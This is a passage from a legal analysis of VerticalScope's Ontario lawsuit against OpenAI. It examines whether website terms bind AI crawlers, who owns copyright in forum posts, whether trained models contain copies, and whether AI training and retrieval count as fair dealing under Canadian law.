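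The lawsuit has made notice easier to prove for later visits, because OpenAI could not plausibly deny knowing about the terms after receiving a claim with them attached. By then the terms also named AI training. VerticalScope's contract case is therefore probably strongest for visits since mid-2026. Those visits matter for its request to stop further copying, but much less for its allegations about the previous ten years.

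Canadian courts decide whether a party has accepted a website's terms by asking what a reasonable observer would conclude from its conduct. The absence of a human reader doesn't settle the question, because Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act allows contracts to form through "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that software can never make a contract on its behalf.

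OpenAI has a better argument, which is that a crawler requests pages in much the same way whether or not a site has terms, so its requests are very weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to anything. VerticalScope could reply that people at OpenAI decided to send the crawler and could have kept it away. That reply is convincing only if those people knew, or clearly should have known, that continuing to visit would count as agreement, so in practice acceptance depends heavily on notice.

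A single first visit would be especially weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to the terms, because a visitor has to load a page to find them, and under the terms loading the page already counts as acceptance. If GPTBot came back every day for two years, OpenAI would have had far more opportunity to find and consider them. Registering an account would be stronger evidence still, but VerticalScope does not allege that OpenAI ever did so.

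OpenAI's weakest objection is probably that there was no consideration. VerticalScope would say that it gave OpenAI access to the site in return for a promise to follow the rules. OpenAI might respond that everyone could read the tire thread for free. But a website owner can offer free access on conditions, and courts do not usually ask whether an exchange was a good bargain.

### Century 21 and Blacklock's

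The best Canadian precedent for VerticalScope is *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications*, a 2011 decision of the British Columbia Supreme Court. Rogers's property search site, Zoocasa, had copied listings from the website of Century 21, a real estate company. The court enforced the website's browsewrap terms even though Zoocasa had never clicked to accept them.

In a passage quoted by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, the judge required a website owner to bring its terms to the user's attention, make them available to read and obtain some form of acceptance. The judge did not hold that any terms at the bottom of a page bind every visitor. The prominence of the terms matters, as does the kind of user, since a business that visits often is easier to bind than a consumer who visits once.

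Like Zoocasa, OpenAI is a business accused of copying pages automatically and repeatedly, and it has similar terms of its own. The last point counted against Zoocasa, and VerticalScope seems to have drafted its claim with this in mind. It pleads that people who use OpenAI's services agree to terms that forbid them to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that such terms are meaningless. But Zoocasa knew about Century 21's terms and carried on copying. VerticalScope still has to prove that OpenAI knew what VerticalScope's terms contained, and the fact that OpenAI has similar terms doesn't show this.

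The Federal Court was stricter in a 2016 case about Blacklock's Reporter, an Ottawa news service with a paywall. Officials in the federal finance department had received and shared some of its articles, and the publisher sued for copyright infringement. The court accepted that deliberately breaking accepted terms could count against a claim of fair dealing. But the publisher had to show that its terms prohibited the sharing and that the person involved knew about the restriction, and it failed to do so. According to the passage Sookman quotes, the publisher could simply have asked subscribers to confirm that they had read and accepted the terms. The court also refused to infer agreement from "the supposed sophistication of users".

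That last phrase could hurt VerticalScope, which may want to argue that a company as sophisticated as OpenAI must know that websites have terms. But the cases differ. Blacklock's sold subscriptions and had an obvious moment to ask for agreement, while an open forum has none unless it shows every reader a click-through screen. The officials were also reading and sharing only a few articles, whereas VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI planned and carried out copying on an industrial scale.

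The two decisions are less opposed than their results suggest, because in both the judge cared about whether the user knew of the terms. Zoocasa did, but Blacklock's could not show that the officials did. Neither decision binds the Ontario Superior Court, but a judge there would probably want evidence of what OpenAI knew. An internal email discussing the terms of forum websites might help VerticalScope more than arguments about browsewrap.

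### What the Toronto Star ruling decided about terms

An Ontario judge has already considered website terms in a case against OpenAI, though only at an early stage. In *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025), Justice Kimmel had to decide whether the news publishers could sue in Ontario, which depended partly on whether the dispute involved contracts made there. Relying on *Century 21*, she found "a good arguable case" that the publishers' terms bound OpenAI and that OpenAI had broken them by scraping the sites and using the content commercially.

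A good arguable case is a low threshold. The judge works mainly from the plaintiff's allegations and does not decide whether they are true. Cottier and McCann point out in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* that the court did not address the merits of the claim. The publishers still have to prove at trial that a contract existed.

Sookman criticises the contract finding for skipping the ordinary requirements of contract law. In his view, Justice Kimmel should have considered whether OpenAI knew about the terms, how visible they were to its crawlers, and whether the sites used robots.txt or similar signals to refuse scraping. He also objects that she did not explain how a visit by an autonomous program showed acceptance, or address cases such as Blacklock's.

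These are good questions for a trial but less persuasive reasons for ending the case before one, because the answers depend on evidence that the parties had not yet exchanged. Still, Sookman is right that the ruling offers little guidance on how a court should apply *Century 21* to crawlers. VerticalScope can cite the ruling to show that its contract claim is arguable, but not as a decision that browsewrap terms bind AI companies.

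OpenAI lost its appeal in the publishers' case (listed by Sookman as 2026 ONCA 814, with reasons by Justice B.W. Miller). The appeal was about jurisdiction, so the case can go ahead, but whether the publishers' terms bind OpenAI has not been finally decided. If that case reaches trial first, a ruling on the terms could influence VerticalScope's case, although the publishers' terms have different wording and a different history.

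### Crawlers working for OpenAI

VerticalScope's claim of interference with contracts covers visits by outside crawling services, which it says also accepted its terms. Lawyers usually call this kind of claim inducing breach of contract. In *Drouillard v. Cogeco Cable* (2007), the Ontario Court of Appeal required a plaintiff to prove four things:

1. The defendant knew about the contract between the plaintiff and someone else.
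2. The defendant intended to cause that other person to break it.
3. The defendant's conduct did cause the breach.
4. The plaintiff suffered damage as a result.

This makes the claim harder to prove than an ordinary breach of contract. Suppose a crawling service copied the tire thread and sent it to OpenAI. VerticalScope would first have to show that the terms bound the service, which raises the same problems of notice and acceptance. It would then have to show that OpenAI knew about that contract and meant the service to break it, or at least knew that a breach was practically certain. Knowing only that many website owners object to scraping probably would not be enough.

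VerticalScope says OpenAI was aware of the agreements "at all material times", but it does not explain how OpenAI knew. It may be able to prove this from OpenAI's documents. An order in which OpenAI listed redflagdeals.com as a target and told the contractor to ignore the site's terms would be excellent evidence. A general order for "public web text" would be much weaker, because OpenAI might not have known which sites the contractor would visit.

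VerticalScope says these companies worked under OpenAI's "direction and control", which is in some tension with its interference claim. The more closely OpenAI controlled a crawler, the easier it is to treat the crawler's visits as OpenAI's own and sue OpenAI directly for breach. The interference claim fits better if the crawling service was an independent business that made its own contract with VerticalScope. VerticalScope can plead both possibilities, and may have to until it learns what the arrangements were.

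Both claims are harder to make for text that OpenAI got from Common Crawl. If OpenAI took the tire thread from the archive without visiting RedFlagDeals, it did not accept the site's terms on that occasion. Inducement is also difficult to show because VerticalScope does not allege that OpenAI directed Common Crawl's collection. VerticalScope could argue that OpenAI had already accepted the terms on another visit, and that the ban on copying material from the site also covers copies held in any archive. The clause is broad enough to be read this way, but a court might hesitate to apply the terms to everything OpenAI later found elsewhere because of one crawler visit. This gap in the claims could be large, since Common Crawl supplied much of the training text for GPT-3.

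### Does copyright law displace these claims?

OpenAI argued in the Toronto Star case that the Copyright Act displaces claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment that are really about copying. Justice Kimmel did not decide this because she held that it was irrelevant to whether her court had the power to hear the dispute. Sookman notes that OpenAI can raise the argument again.

VerticalScope is more exposed than the publishers to the argument that website terms shouldn't override copyright law. The publishers say they hold copyright in the articles they want to stop OpenAI from copying, while VerticalScope wants to control copying of posts for which it doesn't assert an infringement claim. If its terms do everything copyright would do and leave no room for fair dealing, OpenAI can say that VerticalScope has written a private copyright law. Parliament chose which acts infringe, who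 can sue and which uses are fair, and those choices would mean much less if website terms could replace them.

The usual view is that copyright law does not displace contracts, because copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only its parties, and people routinely make contracts about copyrighted works. Canada's Copyright Act has no general clause expressly displacing equivalent rights under provincial law, as the American statute does for state law. Section 89 says that copyright exists only under an Act of Parliament, but a promise not to scrape a website is not necessarily a copyright. VerticalScope appears to have anticipated the dispute, since it pleads that its terms impose duties "different than those under the Copyright Act", including restrictions on how visitors access the sites.

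This argument works better for some terms than for others. A rule against overburdening servers has little to do with copyright, so a court could enforce it without deciding who may copy a post. A rule against automated access is at least partly about the use of VerticalScope's computers. The ban on copying in any way is much closer to copyright, and before July 2024 that ban and the limit on commercial use were most of the relevant terms VerticalScope had.

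The unjust enrichment claim is even more vulnerable because it doesn't depend on a promise. VerticalScope has to show that OpenAI gained, that VerticalScope suffered a corresponding loss, and that there was no legal justification, or "juristic reason", for the gain. If the Copyright Act allowed OpenAI to copy the tire thread, OpenAI could argue that the Act was a juristic reason. And if VerticalScope could not sue for infringement of the thread, a court may question why it should collect a licence fee for the same thread through an unjust enrichment claim. VerticalScope can reply that its loss includes the real cost of building and running the forums, but showing that OpenAI's gain corresponds to that cost would not be easy.

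American courts have examined this question in more detail. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the social media company X sued a data collection business for scraping public posts and selling them. Users kept the copyright in their posts and gave X a non-exclusive licence, an arrangement similar to the one on VerticalScope's forums. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in northern California, dismissed X's complaint. He held that federal copyright law displaced its claims over scraping and selling the posts, because X was trying to use state law to control copying of material whose copyright belonged to others. He later let X pursue narrower claims about strain on its servers.

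OpenAI would almost certainly want an Ontario judge to read that decision. It does not bind Canadian courts, and Judge Alsup applied American rules on conflicts between federal and state law. His reasoning also depended on the balance that the U.S. Congress had struck between copyright owners and the public. But the underlying concern does not depend on American law. A website that invites the public to post may try to decide who can copy those posts even though it does not own them.

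*Reddit v. Anthropic* is closer in subject matter to VerticalScope's case because it involves a forum company and an AI developer. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train its Claude models. Its claims included breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment, interference with contracts and damage to its interest in its servers, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were copyright claims in substance, and Reddit asked to have it sent back. This initial dispute over which court should hear the case tested the displacement argument but did not decide whether Reddit's terms bound Anthropic's crawlers.

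Unlike Reddit, VerticalScope also sues for infringement of copyright in its own articles. If the contract claim fails, it still has the copyright claim. But OpenAI can easily compare the two claims, because the posts and articles are on the same websites and VerticalScope complains about much the same copying of both.

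## Which works the copyright claim covers and which acts would infringe

In paragraphs 87 to 92 of its claim, VerticalScope sues for copyright infringement only over the Owned Works, which do not include the forum posts. When its lawyers at Lenczner Slaght announced the lawsuit, however, they described the more than 2.3 billion posts as a "rich repository" that the law protects "by contract and by copyright".

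The announcement was not wrong, since copyright does protect many of the posts. But that copyright probably belongs to the people who wrote them.

### Why the posts are missing

Under section 13 of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), the author of a work is the first owner of its copyright. The main exception is work that employees do as part of their jobs, so a hobbyist who writes a forum post normally owns the copyright in it. The owner can transfer ("assign") the copyright to someone else or grant an interest in it by licence, but either is valid only if it is in writing and signed by the owner or the owner's agent.

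An exclusive licence counts as an interest in the copyright. It allows the licensee to do something, such as reproduce the work, and bars everyone else from doing it, including the author. A non-exclusive licence is only a permission. It lets a forum display a post, for example, but the author can give the same permission to anyone.

Section 41.23 of the Copyright Act allows a lawsuit by the copyright owner, or by someone who got a right or interest from the owner through an assignment or a written grant. If the person suing is not the owner, the owner must normally become a party to the case too. So even if VerticalScope had an exclusive licence over the posts, it would have to bring in the users who wrote them or persuade a judge to excuse it from doing so. Bringing them in could be difficult, because VerticalScope may know many of its 70 million registered users only by a nickname and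 an email address.

VerticalScope does not say that its licence from users is exclusive. Appendix B of the claim quotes the Terms of Use at length but omits the clause in which users grant the licence. In the first four versions, the lawyers marked an omission at the start of the rules on "Submissions", where such a clause would usually be. The terms say that material on the sites belongs to the website or to "other parties that have licensed their material", which is consistent with users keeping their copyright.

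The licence users grant VerticalScope over their posts is probably non-exclusive. VerticalScope calls itself "the owner or exclusive licensee" of the Owned Works but not of the posts, and it presumably would have claimed the same for the posts if it could. Forums also rarely ask for exclusive rights, because members would then need permission to put their own photos on another site. Even if the licence is exclusive, OpenAI could dispute whether clicking "I agree" counts as signing it. Sookman has written about the same problem in the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

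VerticalScope could address this problem by asking the forum members who wrote its best guides to assign it their copyright along with the right to sue over infringement, as section 13 allows. That might work for a few hundred guides, but not for billions of posts. Members could also sue alongside the website. In the Century 21 case, two real estate agents won statutory damages for the copying of their photos and property descriptions, while Century 21 itself recovered only a nominal sum for breach of contract. No forum members have joined VerticalScope's lawsuit.

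VerticalScope also seeks to cover the posts through a "wide injunction", which would stop OpenAI from infringing copyright in other works, including those in which VerticalScope holds an interest "granted by licence". Under section 39.1 of the Copyright Act, a court can make such an order for a plaintiff who owns the copyright in those other works or has received an interest in it by licence. If the users' licence is non-exclusive, the posts would probably fall outside this order too.

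### A review, a guide and a price

Copyright exists only in original works. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a work is original if its author used skill and judgment to produce it. The work does not have to be novel or creative, but producing it must involve more than a purely mechanical exercise. Legal publishers had sued over photocopies of their law reports. The court found their headnotes (short summaries printed above a judgment) original, but not the judges' reasons, which the publishers had only lightly edited.

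Most content on VerticalScope's sites falls somewhere between a professional article and a remark of a few words.

**A staff review on AutoGuide.com.** A 1,500-word review of a pickup truck is easily original enough for copyright protection. If an employee wrote it on the job, VerticalScope owns the copyright automatically, unless they agreed otherwise. But VerticalScope says only that its writers "are compensated for their written work", which is also true of freelancers. A freelancer owns the copyright until they sign an assignment. If the freelancer granted an exclusive licence instead, VerticalScope could sue but would normally have to add the writer to the case.

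VerticalScope says in paragraph 15 that it owns the Owned Works, but in paragraph 87 that it is their owner or exclusive licensee. OpenAI can therefore ask to see the contracts. A professional publisher should have them for recent articles, but the records may be less complete for old articles on sites that VerticalScope bought.

Section 13 lets staff writers at a newspaper, magazine or "similar periodical" stop their articles from being published elsewhere, unless they have agreed otherwise with their employer. A car news site may or may not count as one. The writers' right would not prevent VerticalScope from suing OpenAI, but it could matter if VerticalScope later tried to license its archive to an AI developer.

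Suppose a member of a Volkswagen forum writes a 3,000-word guide to replacing a timing belt, with photos of each step. The text and photos are original, and the member owns the copyright in both. The copyright covers the member's explanation, not the method itself, so another mechanic can describe the same steps in different words. The member can sue OpenAI over the guide, but VerticalScope can do so only if it has a written assignment or exclusive licence.

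A one-line post giving a price for winter tires, such as "Costco has the 16-inch set for $480 until Sunday", probably has no copyright. It is almost entirely fact, there are only a few natural ways to say it, and writing it takes very little skill or judgment. Neither the member who posted it nor VerticalScope could therefore sue OpenAI for infringement for copying it, and VerticalScope would have to rely on its Terms of Use.

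VerticalScope does not plead a separate copyright in the arrangement of its forums, but it could try to claim copyright in a thread or a whole forum as a compilation. Canadian law protects compilations if someone used skill and judgment to select or arrange the material, even when the individual pieces have no protection. A compilation claim would be difficult here because software does most of the arranging, usually by date or votes. In 2017 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the Toronto Real Estate Board had no copyright in its database of property listings because compiling it was too mechanical. A carefully edited buying guide that draws on forum posts would have a better chance.

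The copyright infringement claim is therefore mainly about content like the AutoGuide.com review. It could still be large, since VerticalScope has been publishing for more than 25 years, but nobody outside the company knows how many Owned Works there are. The News Media Companies (2024), the publishers in the Toronto Star case, also sued OpenAI for infringing copyright in their "Owned Works". Limiting the claim to Owned Works excludes much less of a newspaper's content, because most of what it publishes is its own articles.

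### Copying articles into a dataset

Section 3 of the Copyright Act gives the owner the sole right to reproduce a work, or any substantial part of it, "in any material form whatever". If OpenAI saved the truck review in a training dataset, it reproduced the review, even if no person ever read the copy. In a 2015 case between the CBC and a music rights society, the Supreme Court of Canada held that copies a broadcaster makes internally while preparing a program are also reproductions.

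Copying is VerticalScope's most straightforward allegation of infringement. It also covers a situation the contract claim might not. If OpenAI downloaded an AutoGuide.com review from Common Crawl without ever visiting the site, it may never have accepted the site's terms, but it still made a copy. OpenAI could argue that the copying was fair dealing or took place outside the reach of Canadian law.

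VerticalScope would also have to prove that OpenAI copied particular articles or substantial parts of them, and CIPPIC made the same point about the publishers' lawsuit. VerticalScope has not named any articles so far.

OpenAI's filters may have kept only part of an article, in which case a court would have to decide whether that part was substantial. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Cinar Corporation v. Robinson* (2013), a part is substantial if it represents a substantial portion of the author's skill and judgment, and quality matters more than quantity. Two paragraphs with the reviewer's verdict on the truck's handling might be enough, but a table of engine sizes and towing limits taken from the manufacturer probably would not be.

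Retrieval also involves copying, because ChatGPT's software has to load a page before the model can use it. The Copyright Act exempts temporary copies that are an essential part of a technological process, but only if their sole purpose is to assist a non-infringing use and they last no longer than the process. OpenAI could try to rely on this exception for a page it fetched and discarded, but VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI keeps the pages it retrieves. If it does, the exception would be much less help.

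### Does a trained model contain a copy?

VerticalScope says that "the GPT models themselves" contain reproductions of its works, as do the datasets. OpenAI denies that its models store copies of their training data. A finding that the models do contain copies would matter because OpenAI may have made the dataset copies years ago and on American servers, whereas a model keeps operating and can run on computers in many countries. If the weights contain a copy of the truck review, installing the model on another server makes another copy of the review.

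European courts reached different answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, showed in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It reasoned that the answers matched the lyrics too closely to be a coincidence, so the model must have memorised them, and it treated memorised lyrics in the model's weights as reproductions. The court held that this was so even though the lyrics existed only as numbers spread through the model, because a user could get them out again. The ruling was open to appeal.

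*Getty Images v. Stability AI* involved photographs and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claims about training and the generator's output during the trial. Its only remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, meaning that Stability had dealt in an "infringing copy" by making the model available in Britain. The High Court in London rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that an intangible thing like a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store Getty's photos and never had, even though Stability had used photos to train it. In December, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

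The judges applied different statutes to very different evidence. In Munich, GEMA had answers from the model that closely matched the lyrics. In London, both sides accepted that the model did not store the photos but disputed whether that mattered. One could agree with both rulings by holding that a model contains copies of the works it has memorised but not of every work it learned from.

No Canadian court appears to have decided whether storing text as model weights reproduces it. The words "in any material form whatever" favour VerticalScope because they seem broad enough to cover this. OpenAI could point to *Théberge v. Galerie d'Art du Petit Champlain*, a 2002 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada said that reproduction involves making an additional copy. A gallery had lifted the ink from posters and transferred it to canvas, and the majority held that this was not reproduction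 because there were no more copies at the end than at the start. On this view, the model itself is a reproduction only if it contains a copy of the original text.

VerticalScope would therefore do best with evidence like GEMA's. If a GPT model without web access reproduced most of the truck review, a Canadian judge might well find the German reasoning persuasive. But an ordinary AutoGuide.com review appears in far fewer places online than the lyrics of a famous song, so a model is less likely to have memorised it. VerticalScope might succeed only for a few widely copied articles.

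The answer also affects VerticalScope's allegations that OpenAI "distributes" and "possesses" the works, which are forms of secondary infringement under section 27 of the Copyright Act. A defendant must have dealt with an infringing copy in a listed way, such as distributing it in the course of trade, or possessed it for such a purpose, and must have known or had reason to know that the copy was infringing. Supplying a model to Microsoft could count as distribution if the model contains the review. If it doesn't, VerticalScope would have to show that OpenAI distributed some other copy.

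### Answers that quote and answers that summarise

VerticalScope also accuses OpenAI of communicating its works to the public through ChatGPT. To prove this, VerticalScope must show that a ChatGPT answer contained all or a substantial part of a work, and that OpenAI sent that answer "to the public".

ChatGPT usually sends an answer to one person. In *CCH*, the Supreme Court held that faxing an article to a single lawyer was not a communication to the public, but it suggested that sending the same work repeatedly to many people might be. In 2012 it went further and held that an online music service can communicate a song to the public by streaming it separately to each customer who asks. VerticalScope could compare ChatGPT to such a service. The comparison works better if ChatGPT gives many users the same passage from a review than if one tester extracted it once after a long series of prompts.

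Copyright protects an author's expression, meaning the words and the way the author puts them together, but not the facts or ideas in them. It therefore matters whether an answer copies a post's wording or only restates its content, but VerticalScope complains about answers in "verbatim, near verbatim, summarized or paraphrased form" without distinguishing between them.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to buy a truck reviewed on AutoGuide.com. If ChatGPT repeats four paragraphs of the review, even with a few words changed, it has copied expression. It has not done so if it only says that the reviewer disliked the ride and measured fuel use of 11 litres per 100 kilometres, because those are an opinion and a fact. Naming AutoGuide.com as the source would make little difference to either conclusion, although it could matter to a fair dealing defence.

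Long summaries are harder cases because copying does not have to be word for word. In *Cinar*, the infringing series copied the personalities of the characters and other features of the original, and the Supreme Court compared the two works as a whole. A summary that followed the review point by point, keeping its comparisons and jokes, could take a substantial part of it. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a similar claim against the Toronto AI company Cohere, because news publishers had plausibly alleged that its summaries copied the style and organisation of their articles. She did not decide whether the summaries infringed.

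A short factual answer may be the kind most likely to lose VerticalScope a visitor, because someone who wants to know which tires are on sale doesn't need the original wording. Some of the answers that hurt its business most may therefore not infringe copyright, so its complaint about lost traffic overlaps only partly with its copyright claim.

### Copying by crawlers, users and Microsoft

The Copyright Act also gives owners the sole right to authorise others to copy or communicate their works. VerticalScope says OpenAI authorised infringement by offering its services to users, hiring outside crawlers, using rented cloud servers, and working with partners such as Microsoft.

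The Supreme Court said in *CCH* that to authorise infringement is to sanction, approve or countenance it, and that "countenance" has a strong meaning, closer to encouraging than to tolerating. Supplying equipment that people could use to infringe is not enough. The Law Society had put photocopiers in its library, and the court presumed that it authorised patrons to use them only lawfully. A plaintiff can rebut that presumption by showing that the defendant had enough control over the people who did the copying.

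Outside crawlers are the best of the four examples because a company that pays a contractor to copy AutoGuide.com has plainly approved the copying. VerticalScope would still have to prove that such a contract existed.

OpenAI's liability for what users generate with ChatGPT is harder to determine. OpenAI can compare itself to the library, since it supplies a general tool and users decide what to ask. But a photocopier only copies what a patron puts on it, while a GPT model may supply the copyrighted text itself. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and rejected its argument that users were to blame. If a Canadian court took that approach, OpenAI would have infringed directly and VerticalScope wouldn't need to prove authorisation. VerticalScope also wouldn't need to prove it for copying on rented servers, because OpenAI itself runs its software on them.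 Microsoft's position depends more on whether the models contain copies.

VerticalScope also says OpenAI "induced" infringement. The Copyright Act does not list inducement as a separate form of infringement, and the idea is much better established in Canadian patent law. It is unclear what inducement would add to authorisation here.

The last allegation is that OpenAI provides a service "primarily for the purpose of enabling acts of copyright infringement". Parliament added this kind of liability through the *Copyright Modernization Act* (2012). The service must operate over the internet or another digital network, and someone must actually have infringed copyright online as a result of using it. In judging the service's purpose, a court may consider:

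- whether the provider promoted it as a way to infringe
- whether the provider knew that people were using it for a significant number of infringements
- whether it has significant other uses
- whether the provider could limit infringement, and what it did about it
- how the provider benefited from the infringement
- whether the service would be economically viable without it

VerticalScope asserts that Canadians have used OpenAI's services mainly to enable copyright infringement, and that OpenAI knows this. That description fits a website built for sharing pirated films much better than it fits ChatGPT, which people use to write emails, fix code and plan dinners. VerticalScope also says that OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, but it offers no evidence that most of the Canadians among them use its services to infringe. Unless VerticalScope has evidence it has not yet disclosed, this is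 probably the weakest part of its copyright case.

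## Whether AI training is fair dealing in Canada

OpenAI appealed to American fair use in its comment on the lawsuit, but to defend its copying in Ontario it would have to rely on fair dealing. An American judge can go straight to whether a use was fair. In Canada, the court considers fairness only after the defendant shows that it used the work for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting.

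No Canadian court has decided whether training an AI model meets this test. OpenAI has not publicly pleaded fair dealing against VerticalScope, so the arguments below are ones it could make.

Fair dealing matters mainly for the Owned Works, such as the truck review on AutoGuide.com, because VerticalScope does not sue for infringement over its users' posts. OpenAI would have to prove fair dealing, but in *CCH* the Supreme Court of Canada also called it a "user's right" and told judges not to interpret it restrictively.

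### Is building a commercial model "research"?

In *CCH*, the Law Society's library copied legal materials for lawyers on request, and the court held that lawyers working for profit can still be doing research.

The Supreme Court of Canada broadened the meaning of research further in *Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada v. Bell Canada* (2012) (*SOCAN v. Bell*). Online music stores let customers hear previews of songs, usually 30 to 90 seconds long, before buying. SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted payment for the previews. It argued that research had to be systematic and lead to something new. The court disagreed, holding that research can be "piecemeal, informal, exploratory, or confirmatory" and that a customer deciding which song to buy is doing research.

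OpenAI could argue that if choosing a song counts as research, so does analysing billions of sentences to find out how language works. Its staff test methods and measure the results, and they have published some of their findings, including the paper on GPT-3.

VerticalScope would answer that OpenAI was making a product. The lawyers wanted to read the cases and the customers wanted to hear the songs, but nobody at OpenAI needed to learn about the truck. Almost every company does some research to develop a product, and if that were enough, the Act's list of purposes would exclude very little. A judge might also distinguish between OpenAI's models. Training GPT-2 to see what a model could learn from web pages looks more like research than training the latest model for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

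OpenAI probably has the better argument on the purpose requirement, because the Supreme Court deliberately made it a "relatively low threshold" and left the harder analysis to the question of fairness. But neither case involved anything like a language model, and a judge could reasonably decide that product development doesn't qualify.

### The developer's purpose or the user's?

The music stores offered previews to sell songs, but the court looked at what customers used the previews for. In *CCH*, it had likewise considered the lawyers' purpose rather than the library's.

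This approach suits retrieval. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to buy the truck is doing consumer research, and OpenAI can say that it fetches the review for them, much as the library's staff copied a case for a lawyer. OpenAI would not have to prove what each user wanted, because *CCH* allows a defendant to rely on its general practice. But the library had a written policy under which staff made single copies for stated purposes and referred requests for more than about 5% of a volume to a librarian, who could refuse. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it could show similar limits, such as a cap on how much ChatGPT quotes from a page.

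The user's purpose gives OpenAI a weaker fair dealing defence for training. OpenAI may have copied a truck review years before anyone asked the model about that truck, and people also use the model to write poems and fix code. At the training stage, OpenAI is itself the user of the review, so it would have to rely mainly on its own research as the purpose of the copying.

OpenAI's motives could matter even for retrieval. In *Alberta (Education) v. Access Copyright*, a case about photocopying for school classes decided the same day as *SOCAN v. Bell*, the Supreme Court majority warned that a copier cannot rely on a user's purpose while pursuing a separate one that makes the dealing unfair. VerticalScope could argue that selling subscriptions and advertising is such a purpose. But the music stores in *SOCAN v. Bell* also wanted to make money, so a profit motive alone would not defeat the defence.

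### Was copying for training fair?

In *CCH*, the Supreme Court set out six factors for judging fairness:

1. **Purpose:** the defendant's real motive. Commercial research may be less fair than charitable research.
2. **Character:** what the defendant did with the copies, including how widely it distributed them and whether it destroyed them after use.
3. **Amount:** how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
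4. **Alternatives:** whether the defendant could have used something without copyright, and whether the copying was reasonably necessary.
5. **Nature of the work:** for example, whether it was unpublished or confidential.
6. **Effect:** whether the copy is likely to compete with the original in the market.

The factors have no fixed weights, and a court can consider others.

OpenAI's commercial purpose counts against it, but its handling of the copies may matter more. In *SOCAN v. Bell*, each preview disappeared from the customer's computer after it played, whereas OpenAI told Canada's privacy regulators that it kept its web data to train successive models. OpenAI could respond that it kept the datasets to itself, and that the Supreme Court was mainly worried about the wide distribution of many copies, but that response is weaker if the models also contain copies. Ismine Osman, writing about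 the publishers' lawsuit on the legal blog ABlawg, thinks much will depend on whether training retains the authors' expression or only analyses it for statistical patterns.

Industry custom can also bear on the character of the dealing. OpenAI can point out that AI developers commonly train on web pages without asking permission, while VerticalScope can point to the licensing agreements it says OpenAI has signed with publishers and online platforms.

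On the amount factor, OpenAI probably copied most or all of the review, whereas a 30-second preview is about an eighth of a four-minute song. Copying a whole work is not always unfair, and the court gave the example of a researcher who needs a complete academic article. The scale of OpenAI's copying would also help VerticalScope less than it might expect. SOCAN argued that customers heard an average of ten previews for every song they bought, but the court held that amount means the share taken from each work, partly because counting the total would make most large online services look unfair. The total can matter under the character factor, but that factor concerns how widely copies spread, and OpenAI's datasets were internal.

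The alternatives factor is awkward for both sides. OpenAI could have trained on books whose copyright had expired, but a model trained only on old books could not answer questions about a new truck. VerticalScope could reply that OpenAI could have left out any one website, including AutoGuide.com, without noticeably weakening its models. If that is true, VerticalScope's claim that its content is "uniquely valuable" for training is harder to believe.

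VerticalScope also complains that OpenAI could have bought a licence, but the court held in *CCH* that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness. Otherwise, an owner could make any unpaid use unfair by offering to sell a licence.

The nature of the work matters less. The review was public and not confidential, which helps OpenAI a little, although training does not bring it to more readers. VerticalScope could also argue that its Terms of Use prohibited the copying, which might count against OpenAI if OpenAI knew about the terms.

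On the remaining factor, the effect on the market, VerticalScope says OpenAI's services replace visits to its sites, discourage advertisers and reduce the value of licences. Saving the review in a dataset takes no readers away, so any loss comes later, from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would say that those answers mostly compete by supplying facts and opinions, which copyright does not protect. It would add that a lost licence fee cannot prove unfairness, because OpenAI owes a fee only if the copying was unfair.

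VerticalScope would need good evidence of market harm even though OpenAI has the burden of proving fair dealing. In *CCH*, the court noted that the library had no access to information about the publishers' markets, and that the publishers could have provided evidence of harm but did not. VerticalScope knows how many people read each AutoGuide.com article before and after ChatGPT's launch. It would still have to separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, such as changes in Google's search results.

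OpenAI could win or lose on whether training is fair dealing. The Supreme Court's generous reading of fair dealing helps OpenAI, but the company probably copied whole works and kept them, whereas the online music stores in SOCAN v. Bell offered short excerpts that customers could not keep. OpenAI's chances would improve considerably if it could show that it deletes articles after training and that its models rarely reproduce them.

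### Was retrieval fair?

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT today whether the truck is comfortable, and it fetches the truck review. The user's purpose is research, and OpenAI copies the page to answer one question from one person. If OpenAI then deletes the page, the copying looks a lot like a music preview. VerticalScope alleges that OpenAI keeps both the pages it fetches and the answers that draw on them, which would weaken the comparison.

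The amount copied depends on which copy the court considers. ChatGPT's software may load an entire review but show the user only two sentences. OpenAI would want the court to focus on those two sentences, since the user never receives the rest. An answer that reproduced four paragraphs of the review would be much harder to defend.

VerticalScope has a stronger argument about alternatives for ChatGPT's summaries than for training. Customers could not find out how a song sounded without hearing some of it, but a person interested in the truck can open the review for free, and ChatGPT could provide a link. OpenAI would say that reading ten reviews takes an hour and that a short comparison is reasonably necessary for useful research. That argument is fair for a comparison of several reviews but less persuasive when ChatGPT summarises only one.

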